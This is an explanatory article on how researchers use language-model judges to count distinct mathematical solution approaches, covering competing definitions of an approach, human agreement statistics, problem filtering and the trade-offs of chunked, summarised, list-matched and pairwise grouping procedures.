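# Counting distinct reasoning approaches with language model judges: how reliable the counts are

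## What is being counted, and why a language model does the counting

Suppose a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, writes three solutions to the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0, whose roots are 2 and 3. The first puts the coefficients into the quadratic formula and shows every line of algebra. The second uses the same formula but goes almost directly to x = (5 ± 1)/2. The third factors the left side into (x − 2)(x − 3). The three solutions use only two approaches, where an approach is the main idea by which a solution reaches its answer. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Rewarding the Rare* to distinguish approaches, which they call strategies, from surface variation, meaning differences in wording, notation, order of steps or level of detail that leave the approach unchanged.

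Researchers who study how models reason need to count the distinct approaches in thousands of solutions to difficult problems, so they usually use a second language model, called the judge. For each problem, the judge reads the solutions and sorts them into groups, one per approach, with each solution in exactly one group. The count is the number of groups. Papers call this process clustering.

A judge can make two kinds of error. It over-splits if it gives the terse quadratic-formula solution a group of its own, which raises the count to three. It over-merges if it groups all three solutions together because they all "solve the quadratic", which lowers the count to one. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that over-splitting was the common error in early trials, where the judge separated solutions over notation, formatting or a final check of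 the answer. Whether a split is a mistake depends on how an approach is defined, and definitions differ. In one of their own prompts, Lee and colleagues tell the judge to treat any problem that reduces to a standard quadratic as having a single approach.

Most of the solutions come from sampling. A language model draws each word partly at random, so the same problem yields a new text every time. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. The usual score for a batch of rollouts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k rollouts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p and the rollouts are independent, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses this formula, which gives a model that is right one time in five a pass@16 of about 97%. Rollouts are also used in reinforcement learning with verifiable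 rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check and makes successful rollouts more likely.

### Agreement on six solutions

Researchers test how well a judge groups solutions by comparing its groups with a person's. Suppose there are six invented solutions to the same quadratic equation. Solutions 1, 2 and 3 use the quadratic formula, and solution 3 also substitutes the roots back into the equation at the end. Solutions 4 and 5 factor, and solution 6 completes the square. The table compares a person's grouping with a judge's, and with that of a useless judge that puts every solution in its own group.

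| | Groups | Count | Agreement with the person over all pairs (Rand index) | Cohen's kappa over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | {1, 2, 3} {4, 5} {6} | 3 | | |
| Judge | {1, 2} {3} {4, 5, 6} | 3 | 11/15 = 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Useless judge | {1} {2} {3} {4} {5} {6} | 6 | 11/15 = 0.73 | 0 |

The person's groups and the judge's groups have no shared names, so the comparison uses pairs of solutions. Six solutions make 15 pairs. The person groups four of these pairs together (1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 4–5), and so does the judge (1–2, 4–5, 4–6 and 5–6). They both join two of the same pairs and separate nine of the same pairs, so they agree on 11 of the 15. This share is the raw agreement, and when it covers every pair it is also the Rand index.

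Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The person and the judge each join 4 of the 15 pairs. Two labellers joining pairs independently at that rate would agree on (4/15)² + (11/15)² = 0.61 of them. Kappa divides the observed agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.73 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61) = 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. *On the Equivalence of Cohen's Kappa and the Hubert-Arabie Adjusted Rand Index* (Warrens, 2008) proved that kappa computed over pairs equals the adjusted Rand index used in clustering research.

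The person and the judge both count three approaches, but their groupings differ a good deal. The judge split the formula solutions too finely and grouped the last three too broadly, and these errors cancelled out in the count. A matching count is therefore weak evidence of a good grouping.

The Rand index is weak evidence too. The useless judge scores the same as the other judge because most pairs belong apart and it keeps everything apart. Warrens and van der Hoef (2019) show in *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs* that the index is generally determined largely by pairs that neither grouping joins. The useless judge does get a kappa of 0, but kappa shares another weakness with the Rand index. A group of n solutions contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so large groups dominate both measures and a group of one contributes no pairs, even though it matters as much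 to the count as any other group. Suppose 13 of 16 solutions share an approach and the other three each have their own. A judge that lumps those three together reports two approaches instead of four, yet its Rand index is 0.975 and its kappa is 0.94.

Raw agreement also depends on which pairs are tested. If half the test pairs are ones the person joined and half are ones the person separated, the first judge in the table would score about 66% on average instead of 73%. Lee and colleagues balanced their human-labelled pairs this way, so a percentage from their test is not comparable with a Rand index from another test.

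### What the count is for

One use of these counts is to describe a model's range. For *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 80 problems from American school mathematics competitions and collected 217 distinct human approaches to them from Art of Problem Solving, a website where enthusiasts post solutions. Four leading models solved 95% to 100% of the problems when asked only for a solution. When asked for several approaches to each problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 184 valid ones in total, DeepSeek-V3.2 152, GPT-5.4 151 and Claude Opus 4.6 110. The count thus clearly separates models that accuracy hardly distinguishes. The comparison with people is uneven, because each model was queried once per problem while the human approaches were pooled from a whole community. But Yang and colleagues ran the models twice more on 20 of the problems, and after three runs the best model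 had still found only 39 of 55 human approaches.

Users do not always want a high count. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* that a model with varied proofs offers more insights to someone doing research or presenting alternatives, while a model with little variety is more consistent across users.

Counting approaches can also reveal a side effect of training that accuracy does not measure. Lee and colleagues found fewer approaches after RLVR in every model they trained, although the models had become more accurate.

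The remaining use comes at answer time. Sampling many rollouts and settling on one answer is a standard way to improve accuracy with extra computation, known as test-time scaling. The simplest method is majority voting, which takes the final answer that the most rollouts reach. Rollouts that share an approach may well share its mistakes, so it seems sensible to vary the approaches. A simple calculation shows the benefit for pass@k. Suppose one approach succeeds 40% of the time on some problem and another never does. Four rollouts that all follow one approach, picked at random, contain a correct solution about 44% of the time on average. Two rollouts of each approach contain one 64% of the time, even though the average rollout is right 20% of the time in both cases.

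Lee and colleagues tested this with the number of samples held fixed. They used competition problems from the MATH dataset, keeping only those for which they could find at least three distinct, workable approaches. GPT-5.2 wrote a short plan for each approach, and a smaller model generated several solutions from each plan. The researchers then assembled sets of 4, 8 or 16 solutions drawn equally from one, two or four plans. The average quality of a single solution was the same in every condition, so any difference in the final result had to come from the mix of plans. Besides majority voting, they tried best-of-N, which uses the solution rated highest by a scoring model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with 16 samples.

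| Model writing the solutions | Rule | 1 approach | 2 approaches | 4 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Majority voting | 58.1 | 62.9 | 64.9 |
| | Best-of-N | 67.0 | 70.9 | 72.7 |
| | pass@16 | 81.7 | 84.6 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Majority voting | 45.0 | 51.4 | 57.4 |
| | Best-of-N | 46.5 | 51.4 | 54.9 |
| | pass@16 | 69.3 | 74.1 | 77.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Majority voting | 65.2 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
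| | Best-of-N | 72.6 | 76.3 | 78.8 |
| | pass@16 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 89.2 |

For Qwen2.5-3B, the accuracy of majority voting rose from 58.1% with one approach to 64.9% with four. The 95% intervals overlap slightly (54.6 to 61.7 and 61.1 to 68.8), but both conditions use the same problems, and the interval for the problem-by-problem difference excludes zero, as it does for every model and rule in the table. With Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-4o-mini, a vote among four solutions that each used a different approach did slightly better than a vote among sixteen that all used the same one.

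These gains are probably near the upper end of what a user would see, because the problems had several workable approaches and a stronger model wrote the plans. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own plans, going from one approach to four raised the majority-voting score by 2.4 points (67.4% to 69.8%) instead of 6.4, and the best-of-N gain at 16 samples was no longer statistically significant.

The model must also be able to carry out the approaches. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B on responses that solve a problem by three approaches, and another on responses that present one approach in three formats. The first copy was 11.7 points more accurate than the second on problems whose alternative approaches the model could execute. On 30 problems whose alternatives only a stronger model had executed, the advantage was 3.5 points, and the interval included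 zero.

Other researchers have reached similar results with different methods. *Countdown* is a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target. A model can search for the combination depth-first, following one line to its end, or breadth-first, extending many lines at once. In *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025), balancing the samples between the two searches raised pass@1024 by up to 8%, and by up to 20% on puzzles chosen to be hard for one of them. This requires no judge because the two approaches are known in advance, whereas in ordinary mathematics the approaches must first be identified. *Mitigating Strategy-Selection Bias in Reasoning for More Effective Test-Time Scaling* (2025) extracts a list of candidate approaches, for instance by asking the model for one, and divides the samples equally among them. It then discards samples that seem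 to come from overly complex approaches and takes a vote among the rest. *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026) likewise treats the k attempts as one coordinated plan. If two items on such a list are really the same approach, some of the samples go to duplicates.

### Why people do not do all the counting

The first obstacle to counting approaches by hand is the number of solutions. To measure one trained model, Lee and colleagues grouped up to 64 correct solutions to each of 150 problems, or as many as 9,600 in total. One person spending two minutes on each would need 320 hours to read them all, and the study's main comparison alone covered ten models. The language model judge grouped one model's solutions for about $7. The study's human labels cover only 80 pairs of solutions.

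Grouping solutions by hand is even less practical during training. Hu and colleagues group rollouts during training to reward the rarer approaches. They trained on 8,523 mathematics problems with eight rollouts each, so one pass through the set produces about 68,000 solutions, and training cannot continue until each batch has been grouped. For an evaluation after training, they matched solutions to human approaches by hand, but for only 20 problems.

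The work also takes mathematical skill. One of Lee and colleagues' examples asks for the length of an angle bisector in a triangle with sides 9, 12 and 15. Of six correct solutions, four use a formula for the bisector's length, one uses Stewart's theorem and one uses the law of cosines. All six begin by splitting the opposite side in the same ratio, so a reader has to compare the later steps to tell the approaches apart. A reader who knows that the bisector formula follows from Stewart's theorem also has to decide whether to count those two approaches as one. Lee and colleagues recruited 17 annotators, all with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field, to label their 80 pairs. Yang and colleagues say they limited their study to 80 problems because classifying approaches takes expert effort.

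Researchers therefore ask people to review only some of the solutions. Yang and colleagues had two language models label all 924 model-written solutions, then sent people the 184 on which the models disagreed, plus a sample of the rest. Lee and colleagues used human labels to test the judge and then let it work alone. In both designs, most of the final count depends on verdicts that no person has read. The judge returns a count even when it has split one approach into several or merged different approaches into one, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their own judge may misgroup problems whose lines of reasoning overlap. Readers therefore need to know when the judge's count can be trusted.

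## Defining a different approach and choosing problems that have several

A judge needs a definition of "different approach" to group solutions, and researchers have given their judges quite different ones. Lee and colleagues treat two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of their mathematical tools, their setup of the problem, or their viewpoint. For example, one solution might use algebra and the other geometry, one might define an auxiliary function while the other substitutes directly, or one might put a figure on coordinate axes while the other reasons from the figure itself.

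Yang and colleagues look for the single decisive reasoning step that gives the argument its form, which can be the opening insight or a step near the end. They define the approaches separately for each problem, so casework (splitting a problem into cases and solving each one) can be an approach to one problem and a detail in another.

Hu and colleagues treat an approach as a plan, or a way of breaking the problem into parts. They tell the judge to separate solutions only when the overall strategies are completely distinct, and to ignore differences in sub-steps. They also ask it to state its own criteria before grouping, which leaves part of the definition to the judge.

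*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to explore more approaches, uses the strictest test for sameness. Two solutions share a group only if they have the same overall strategy and use the same technique at every key step. In one example from the prompt, a solver can remove the absolute values from |5x − 1| = |3x + 2| by splitting into two cases, testing intervals of the number line or squaring both sides, and these count as three approaches. An arithmetic slip does not create a new approach. That rule matters because this judge also groups wrong solutions, whereas Lee and colleagues group only correct ones.

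### Four solutions to one problem

A problem that Yang and colleagues took from a 2019 American competition shows how much the definition matters. A child has two red, three blue and four green cubes and builds a tower eight cubes high, with one cube left over. How many different towers are possible? The answer is 1,260, and there are at least four ways to get it:

- Bijection: put the leftover cube on top. Every eight-cube tower then matches exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, and there are 9!/(2!3!4!) = 1,260 of those.
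- Casework: ask which colour the leftover cube has. There are 280 towers if it is red, 420 if it is blue and 560 if it is green.
- Generating function: write a polynomial for each colour, in which the power of x records how many cubes of that colour the tower uses. Multiply the three polynomials, take the coefficient of x⁸, which is 1/32, and multiply it by 8!.
- Inclusion–exclusion: start from all 3⁸ = 6,561 ways to colour eight positions. Subtract the colourings that use too many red, blue or green cubes (3,489, 1,697 and 577), then add back the 406 and 56 that this subtracts twice.

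Yang and colleagues count the bijection as one approach and group every other solution under a second, casework. They regard the generating function as the same casework in algebraic form. The arithmetic is consistent with this, since the coefficient 1/32 is the sum 1/144 + 1/96 + 1/72, and multiplying those three terms by 8! gives 280, 420 and 560. Inclusion–exclusion is a less obvious fit, because its cases are the colours a tower overuses, not the colour of the leftover cube, but they still coded it as casework when GPT-5.4 produced it.

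The table compares this coding with the codings the other definitions would give. Only the first row is the researchers' own; the other three apply each definition's wording to the same solutions.

| Definition | Groups | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive move (Yang and colleagues) | {bijection} {casework, generating function, inclusion–exclusion} | 2 |
| Plan or decomposition (Hu and colleagues) | {bijection} {casework, generating function} {inclusion–exclusion} | 3 |
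| Tools, structure or viewpoint (Lee and colleagues) | each solution alone | 4 |
| Overall strategy and key techniques (Orney and colleagues) | each solution alone | 4 |

The counts in the last two rows would differ if there were a fifth solution that also used casework but counted the 280 towers by placing the single red cube (8 ways) and then choosing positions for the three blue ones (35 ways). For Orney and colleagues, that could be a new technique at a key step, and so a fifth approach. Lee and colleagues would probably call it the same approach carried out differently.

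These differences in definition also affect comparisons between studies. A model that averages three approaches per problem under one definition may not use a wider range of approaches than a model that averages two under another.

### Definitions that shift within a study

Lee and colleagues word their definition in three ways. Their human labellers were given the three kinds of difference but no guidance on doubtful cases. The judge was given the same three kinds, plus an instruction to merge approaches when in doubt or when they are "equivalent reformulations of the same core idea". Under that instruction, the judge would probably merge the generating function approach with the casework, which would lower the count for the cube problem to three. The third wording, in the prompt used to generate candidate approaches, also accepts a difference in proof style, such as induction instead of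 contradiction.

Yang and colleagues' problem-by-problem labels have a similar weakness. In another of their problems, a player starts at 0, tosses a coin eight times and moves one step right for heads or left for tails. The task is to find the probability that the player reaches 4 at some point. One human approach sorts the sequences of tosses by when they first reach 4, which can happen after four, six or eight tosses. Another counts paths in Pascal's triangle and also adds up first arrivals after four, six and eight tosses. Yang and colleagues list these as two approaches, although both use the same cases and differ only in how they describe them. They merged solutions to the cube problem for that reason.

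Human reviewers can also apply criteria that are not in the definition. One problem is to find the largest set of numbers from 1 to 25 in which no two members add up to a member. The two models that Yang and colleagues used as coders disagreed about whether a solution by Gemini was new, and the human reviewers decided that it was. In their explanation, the reviewers conceded that the solution resembles a known approach but credited it with more mathematical creativity, which is not part of the definition.

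Hu and colleagues seem to use a finer definition for evaluation than for training. For evaluation, they collected three to five human write-ups for a typical problem and manually merged those that shared a core plan. This left five approaches for one geometry problem. One combines the power of a point (a theorem about lines that cut a circle) with the law of cosines, and another uses only trigonometry. A judge that separates only completely distinct strategies could easily count those two as one.

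They acknowledge that what counts as a high-level strategy depends on the task, so their prompts differ by task. In physics, the judge sorts solutions by physical principle, so conservation of energy, Newton's second law and Lagrangian mechanics count as three approaches, but a different choice of coordinates doesn't count as a new one. In medicine, they ask the judge to devise its own classification.

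### Where the idea comes from

Yang and colleagues take their notion of an approach from mathematics education, particularly Roza Leikin's work on mathematical creativity and flexibility. They cite, for example, a 2012 study by Anat Levav-Waynberg and Leikin on multiple-solution tasks in geometry, which ask a student to solve one problem in several ways. Jon Star and Bethany Rittle-Johnson have studied how flexibly students solve equations, but Yang and colleagues consider that kind of variation too procedural to count. The three approaches to Orney and colleagues' absolute-value equation seem to differ in this procedural way.

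Logicians ask a stricter version of the question, which is when two proofs are the same. David Hilbert touched on it in a 24th problem that he considered for the list he presented in Paris in 1900 but left out. The historian Rüdiger Thiele found the problem in Hilbert's notebooks about a century later. Most of it concerns how to judge the simplicity of a proof, but *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) picks out a passage that poses a different problem. Given two proofs of a theorem, Hilbert wanted mathematicians to continue until they could derive each proof from the other, or could see clearly which different conditions and aids the two proofs use. Identifying those conditions and aids is similar to comparing proofs by Lee and colleagues' list of tools.

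*Proof Nets and the Identity of Proofs* sets out two trivial definitions of when two proofs are the same. They could count as the same whenever they prove the same formula, or only when they match symbol for symbol. A judge using the first definition would put all correct solutions to a problem in one group, while a judge using the second would put nearly every solution in its own group. Any useful definition has to fall between these two.

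Two logicians proposed answers of that kind. Dag Prawitz's rule applies to proofs in a formal system called natural deduction. It counts two proofs as the same if removing their detours by a standard procedure leaves the same proof, called their normal form. Joachim Lambek represented proofs as arrows, or morphisms, in a category (a mathematical structure made of objects and arrows between them), and counted two proofs as the same if they are the same arrow. If one reads proofs as programs, as logicians often do, Prawitz's rule counts two programs as the same whenever they turn the same inputs into the same outputs, however long each takes. A slow way of sorting a list and a fast one are then identical, though most people would call them different approaches.

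Formal criteria can also contradict a working mathematician's first impression. Euclid proved by arithmetic that there are infinitely many primes, and Hillel Furstenberg proved it with topology. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) describes a way to compare proofs by the content they yield, and by that comparison the two proofs are the same. Lee and colleagues' definition would count them as different because they use different tools. Someone who wants to know how many ideas a model has might prefer to count them as one, while a teacher who wants to show students a range of techniques might prefer to count them as two.

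*Proof identity for mere mortals* (2014) calls the notion of a single proof slippery even in a formal setting. Language models mostly write informal solutions, and none of these criteria applies directly to those. Researchers therefore compare their model judges with human opinions, which are a useful standard only if people agree.

### How far people agree

Two annotators independently decided whether the solutions in each of Lee and colleagues' 80 pairs used the same approach. They agreed on 64 pairs, or 80%. Agreement was 91% in intermediate algebra but only 67% in geometry and 67% in counting and probability.

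Chance alone would produce much of this agreement. With balanced pairs, chance agreement is about 50%, so 80% agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, with about 0.8 for algebra and only about 0.3 for the other two subjects. The sample is also small. Each problem supplied four pairs, so the percentages are only consistent with 44 pairs in algebra and 36 in the other two subjects combined, one of which must have had just 12 pairs from three problems. The gap between algebra and the other subjects is large enough to take seriously, but the exact figure for geometry is unreliable.

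The way Lee and colleagues selected pairs may have made agreement look better than it would be on ordinary solutions. They first labelled the solutions themselves and kept a problem only if they could form two same-approach pairs and two different-approach pairs from one model's solutions. This could have removed problems where the boundary was unclear. They report that their judge matches the final labels 85% of the time, but they chose one in five of those labels themselves, for the 16 pairs on which the two annotators disagreed.

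Yang and colleagues report a much higher figure, a kappa of 0.865, from two pairs of coders who sorted human solutions to 30 problems. One pair reached 0.786 on 14 problems, and the other reached 0.934 on the other 16. The measure is different, though. The coders had named the approaches themselves, so the researchers matched up the names and gave each matched approach a numbered slot. They then checked whether each coder had marked each of the 180 slots, six per problem, as present or absent.

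This procedure can raise agreement. The hard part of the job is deciding whether one coder's "complementary counting" is the same approach as the other's "casework", and that decision was made before agreement was measured. The slots also record only which approaches each coder found, so two coders could file the same solution under different approaches and still agree on every slot.

The empty slots matter too. Yang and colleagues found an average of 2.71 human approaches per problem across their full set, so about half of the six slots had nothing in them. Suppose one coder finds three approaches to a problem and the other merges two of them:

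| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 | Slot 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coder | present | present | present | absent | absent | absent |
| Second coder | present | present | absent | absent | absent | absent |

The coders disagree about the number of approaches, yet they match on five of the six slots, which gives a kappa of 0.67. Without the three empty slots, they would match on two of three, and kappa would be 0.

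The coders disagreed on 12 of the 180 slots, and the reported kappa implies that each coder marked about 80 slots as present. About 86 slots were therefore marked by at least one coder, and about 74 of those by both. Among these 86 slots, agreement was roughly 86%, instead of the 93.3% reported for all 180. That is still high, but it does not show that Yang and colleagues' definition is clearer than Lee and colleagues', because the two studies gave people different tasks. Sorting well-written human solutions may be easier than comparing model outputs in pairs.

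### Finding problems with several approaches

Researchers also have to choose problems that have several workable approaches. If a problem has only one, the correct count is always one, and a judge that groups all solutions together gets a perfect score. Such a problem can reveal when a judge splits one approach into several, but not when it merges different approaches. It also can't show whether training has narrowed the range of approaches a model uses.

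Lee and colleagues therefore filter their problems in four stages:

1. Qwen3-4B, a small model, solves each problem 16 times. The researchers drop the problem if fewer than 20% of the attempts succeed, or if the solutions average fewer than 300 tokens (words or pieces of words).
2. GPT-5.2 writes plans for four different approaches to each remaining problem.
3. Qwen3-4B tries each plan eight times. A plan survives if at least one attempt reaches the correct answer.
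4. GPT-5.2 decides which of the surviving plans are really different. The problem stays only if it has at least three.

The filter kept 2,469 of the 7,500 training problems in the MATH dataset (32.9%), and this run cost about $110. Lee and colleagues set aside 469 of the 2,469 problems for evaluation. They also ran the filter on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, where it kept 9 of 1,319 (0.7%), and on the much harder OlympiadBench, where it kept 328 of 675 (48.6%).

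They conclude that harder problems more often allow several approaches. That is plausible, but the filter may exaggerate the trend. Grade-school problems tend to have short solutions, and the first stage discards problems with short solutions before anyone looks for alternatives. Some of the discarded GSM8K problems may have had three approaches that each took a few lines.

The larger concern is that the filter counts an approach only if it appears in GPT-5.2's plans, and models miss many approaches that people find. In Yang and colleagues' study, the later GPT-5.4 produced 28 of the 39 human approaches to the probability problems but only 28 of the 53 to the geometry problems. GPT-5.2 is a similar model, so the filter probably rejects some geometry problems that have many approaches.

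An approach also counts only if Qwen3-4B can carry it out. Lee and colleagues found the 30 problems from the fine-tuning experiment, whose alternatives only a stronger model had executed, when they gave the third stage to GPT-5.4-mini. They used the weaker model because they wanted approaches that the medium-sized models in their experiments could carry out. But this means the yields depend on what a particular pair of models can do as much as on the problems themselves.

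The last stage is the most troublesome for testing a judge, because GPT-5.2 both decides whether the plans differ and later groups the solutions as the main judge. If it fails to distinguish two approaches, it may exclude problems that depend on that difference, and the test will then miss its over-merging. On 50 problems with human labels, this stage had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.87, so it wrongly rejected more problems than it wrongly accepted. Lee and colleagues also repeated the filtering with a model from another company.

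Yang and colleagues avoid the circularity by starting from solutions people have written. They also included problems with only one recorded human approach, to see whether models could find others. Their published inventory lists 13 such problems, and on 8 of them at least one of the four models found another valid approach. Human records therefore also miss approaches, and a problem may seem to have only one because too few people have written about it.

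## Getting groups and a count from a judge

Once the definition and the problems are settled, the count still depends on how many solutions the judge sees at a time and how the researcher turns the judge's groups into a number.

### All the solutions in one prompt

The simplest procedure gives the judge the problem and every full solution at once. Hu and colleagues do this during training, with eight rollouts per problem, in three steps:

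1. The judge, a larger model from the same family as the one in training, states its criteria and explains in ordinary prose which solutions belong together.
2. A second model reads the explanation and extracts the groups.
3. Another prompt converts the groups into a list of numbers, one per solution. With five solutions, the list [1, 3, 2, 2, 1] means that the first and last share an approach, the third and fourth share another, and the second stands alone.

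This lets the judge explain itself freely, but either of the two conversion steps could also lose a solution or put it in the wrong group. The prompts include repeated instructions to check the total number of solutions. A few lines of ordinary code could do the third step without error.

Orney and colleagues get their groups in one step. For each of eight responses, their judge writes a short description of the overall strategy and key techniques, then assigns a group number. Readers can use the descriptions to check the grouping. The prompt reserves the number 100 for gibberish, off-topic text, bare guesses and answers that use computer code instead of mathematics. The researchers exclude this group from the count because they had seen models in training start to guess answers or write nonsense, and a judge might otherwise count each piece of nonsense as a new approach.

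With a single prompt, the judge can apply one standard to all the solutions, and its verdicts can't contradict one another, because it assigns each solution to a group instead of judging pairs. This also saves computation. Orney and colleagues need to count the approaches in every possible set of four responses from the eight, and one grouping of the eight responses is enough to score all 70 sets.

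The main weakness of judging all the solutions in a single call is the length of the input. Hu and colleagues allow two of their models up to 20,480 tokens per solution, so eight solutions could fill about 164,000 tokens. The judge would have to identify the main idea in each one and keep track of it across the rest. Orney and colleagues cap responses at 4,096 tokens, and they warn that much longer ones would make a single call difficult for many judges. Evaluating 64 solutions per problem creates the same difficulty even when each solution is short.

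### Chunks and representatives

Lee and colleagues deal with length by grouping in two passes:

1. Split the correct solutions into chunks of at most eight.
2. Ask the judge to group each chunk separately.
3. Pick one solution from each resulting group as its representative.
4. Ask the judge to group all the representatives in one call, with the same prompt.
5. Put every solution in the final group of its representative.

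Grouping 64 solutions this way takes nine calls, eight for the chunks and one for the representatives. Grouping one model's solutions to all 150 problems therefore takes at most 1,350 calls and costs about $7, or roughly half a cent per call. Using a discounted batch service and turning off the judge's extended reasoning, which had brought little improvement, kept the cost down.

The second pass can correct over-splitting within a chunk, but not over-merging. If the judge splits one approach into several groups, a representative of each goes to the second pass, where the judge can still join them. If it merges different approaches into one group, the second pass includes only one solution from that group, so the judge can't separate them.

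Rare approaches are the most likely to be lost from the count. Suppose that 63 of 64 solutions to the angle bisector problem use the formula for the bisector's length and one uses Stewart's theorem. The Stewart solution is in a chunk with seven formula solutions. If the judge groups all eight together and a formula solution represents them, the count will leave out the Stewart approach. If the Stewart solution represents them, the count may still be two, but seven formula solutions will be in the wrong group.

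The second pass can also be long. If each of the eight chunks yields three groups, the judge has to sort 24 full solutions in one call, three times the limit for a chunk. An approach that appears in every chunk has eight representatives, and the judge must put all eight in one group or the count will be too high.

### Summaries instead of full solutions

Petrov and colleagues sample four solutions per problem from each model and keep the correct ones. A language model shortens each solution to a summary of its main techniques and tools, and a judge then sorts the summaries from all the models into groups in a single call. With 13 models, that call can cover 52 solutions. They instruct the judge to compare the style of proof, the theorems and tools, and the overall structure, and to ignore minor differences in style, notation and computation.

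Summaries remove much of the surface variation that leads a judge to over-split. In a test covered in a later section, they gave more stable groups than full texts did. If the judge groups all the models' solutions together, a researcher can see whether two models that each use two approaches use the same two. Separate groupings would not show this.

The drawback is that the summariser processes each solution without comparing it to the others, so it can leave out the detail that distinguishes them. For example, a summary that mentions the angle bisector theorem and a length calculation would fit all six sample solutions to the angle bisector problem, but it would hide the difference between using Stewart's theorem and using the law of cosines.

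Long outputs can also contain formatting errors. Petrov and colleagues check the judge's output for these and for internal inconsistencies, and repeat a failed call up to ten times. They exclude the case if it still fails, which happened in fewer than 0.5% of runs.

### Matching to a list of human approaches

A judge can also compare each solution with a list of approaches prepared in advance. Yang and colleagues have coders match each model solution to an approach in their inventory of human approaches or label it as new. When Hu and colleagues match by hand, they count an approach as found if at least one correct rollout follows it.

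The groups then keep the same names across models and runs, and the verdict on one solution doesn't depend on which other solutions are in the batch. In the other procedures, the judge works out the groups afresh for each batch.

But the result is only as complete as the list. Petrov and colleagues found that, on average, 24% of correct model solutions belonged to no group that contained a human solution, ranging from 14% to 32% across models. The figure was 47% for GPT-5.4 on geometry. They attribute many of these cases to computational methods such as complex numbers or coordinates, and they caution that their human solutions are not exhaustive, so an unmatched solution isn't necessarily new mathematics.

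Labeling solutions that use new approaches keeps them from being overlooked, but it doesn't give the number of new approaches. Five solutions with this label may use anywhere from one to five approaches, so someone must still group them.

### Comparing two solutions at a time

The last option is to ask whether two solutions share an approach, and to build groups from the answers. This is the easiest question to ask a judge, and Lee and colleagues asked their human annotators the same question. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) also builds groups from pairwise comparisons, but of responses to open-ended prompts, not mathematical solutions.

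The first problem with comparing solutions in pairs is the number of calls. Sixty-four solutions make 64 × 63/2 = 2,016 pairs, so judging each pair separately would take 2,016 calls per problem, while the chunked procedure takes nine. For 150 problems, that is 302,400 calls per model. Each solution would appear in 63 calls instead of one or two, so the judge would read at least 31 times as much solution text. If the cost rose in proportion, it would go from $7 to more than $200.

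The verdicts may also contradict one another. Take three solutions to x² − 5x + 6 = 0:

- A uses the quadratic formula.
- B completes the square to get (x − 5/2)² = 1/4.
- C factors the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0.

A judge might reasonably classify A and B as the same approach, because one derives the formula by completing the square. It might also classify B and C as the same, because moving the 1/4 to the left gives a difference of two squares, which factors into (x − 2)(x − 3). It might still classify A and C as different. No grouping fits all three verdicts, because if A and C each belong with B, they also belong with each other.

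A judge may label solutions A and B the same, and B and C the same, but A and C different. The researcher then needs a rule for resolving the contradiction, and the choice of rule affects the count. Joining all solutions connected by a chain of "same" verdicts gives one group. Requiring every pair in a group to be judged the same gives two groups, but doesn't determine whether B goes with A or with C.

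Chains are especially likely to merge distinct approaches when there are many solutions. Suppose two approaches have 32 solutions each, giving 1,024 pairs with one solution from each approach. If the judge wrongly calls 1% of such pairs the same, and its errors are independent, it will almost certainly make at least one false link, which is enough to merge the two approaches.

Sequential comparison needs fewer calls. The researcher takes the solutions in order and compares each with one member of every existing group. A solution joins the first group it matches, or starts its own. If 64 solutions end up in four groups, this takes at most 246 calls. However, the result can depend on the order. With the three solutions above, the count is one if B comes first, because A and C both match it, but two if A comes first, because C does not match A.

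The table gives the number of calls each procedure needs for 64 solutions and its main weakness.

| Procedure | Calls for 64 solutions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All in one prompt | 1, plus any calls to extract the groups | The prompt becomes very long |
| Chunks of eight, then representatives | 9 | The second pass can't undo over-merging in a chunk |
| Summaries, then grouping | 65 | A summary may omit the step that matters |
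| Matching to a list | 64, if matched one at a time | The list may be incomplete |
| Every pair | 2,016 | Verdicts may contradict one another |
| Sequential comparison | At most 246 for four groups | The order can change the count |

For most evaluations, the realistic options are chunks, summaries and a list. A single prompt suits small batches, such as the eight rollouts of a training step. Pairwise comparison is most useful for checking a sample of another procedure's groups.

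### Prompt rules against over-splitting

Lee and colleagues responded to the over-splitting in their early trials with three main rules.

The first is to merge when in doubt. The judge may create a separate group only if the difference is substantial, is central to the solution and clearly changes the main route of the proof. Under the prompt's practical test, two solutions usually belong together if the same one-sentence explanation of why the method works fits both.

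The second rule lists differences that do not count:

- notation and variable names
- the order of steps
- the level of detail
- tidying of the algebra
- steps that verify the answer
- equivalent reformulations of the same core idea

The third is a final review. Before answering, the judge must check whether the groups in every pair differ in the core mechanism or only in execution. It must merge two groups that share tools, structure and viewpoint, even if their steps look different.

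The judge must also give each group a short name and describe its core idea in one or two sentences. This makes the one-sentence test easier to apply and lets a person check the groups without rereading every solution.

The angle bisector solutions show why a judge needs the rules. Four of the six use the bisector formula. Three of those four first note that the triangle has a right angle, which the formula doesn't need. One writes the formula with a square root, and another leaves the length squared until the end. A judge that treated these differences as important could count one approach as three or four. Lee and colleagues report that their judge grouped the six solutions correctly.

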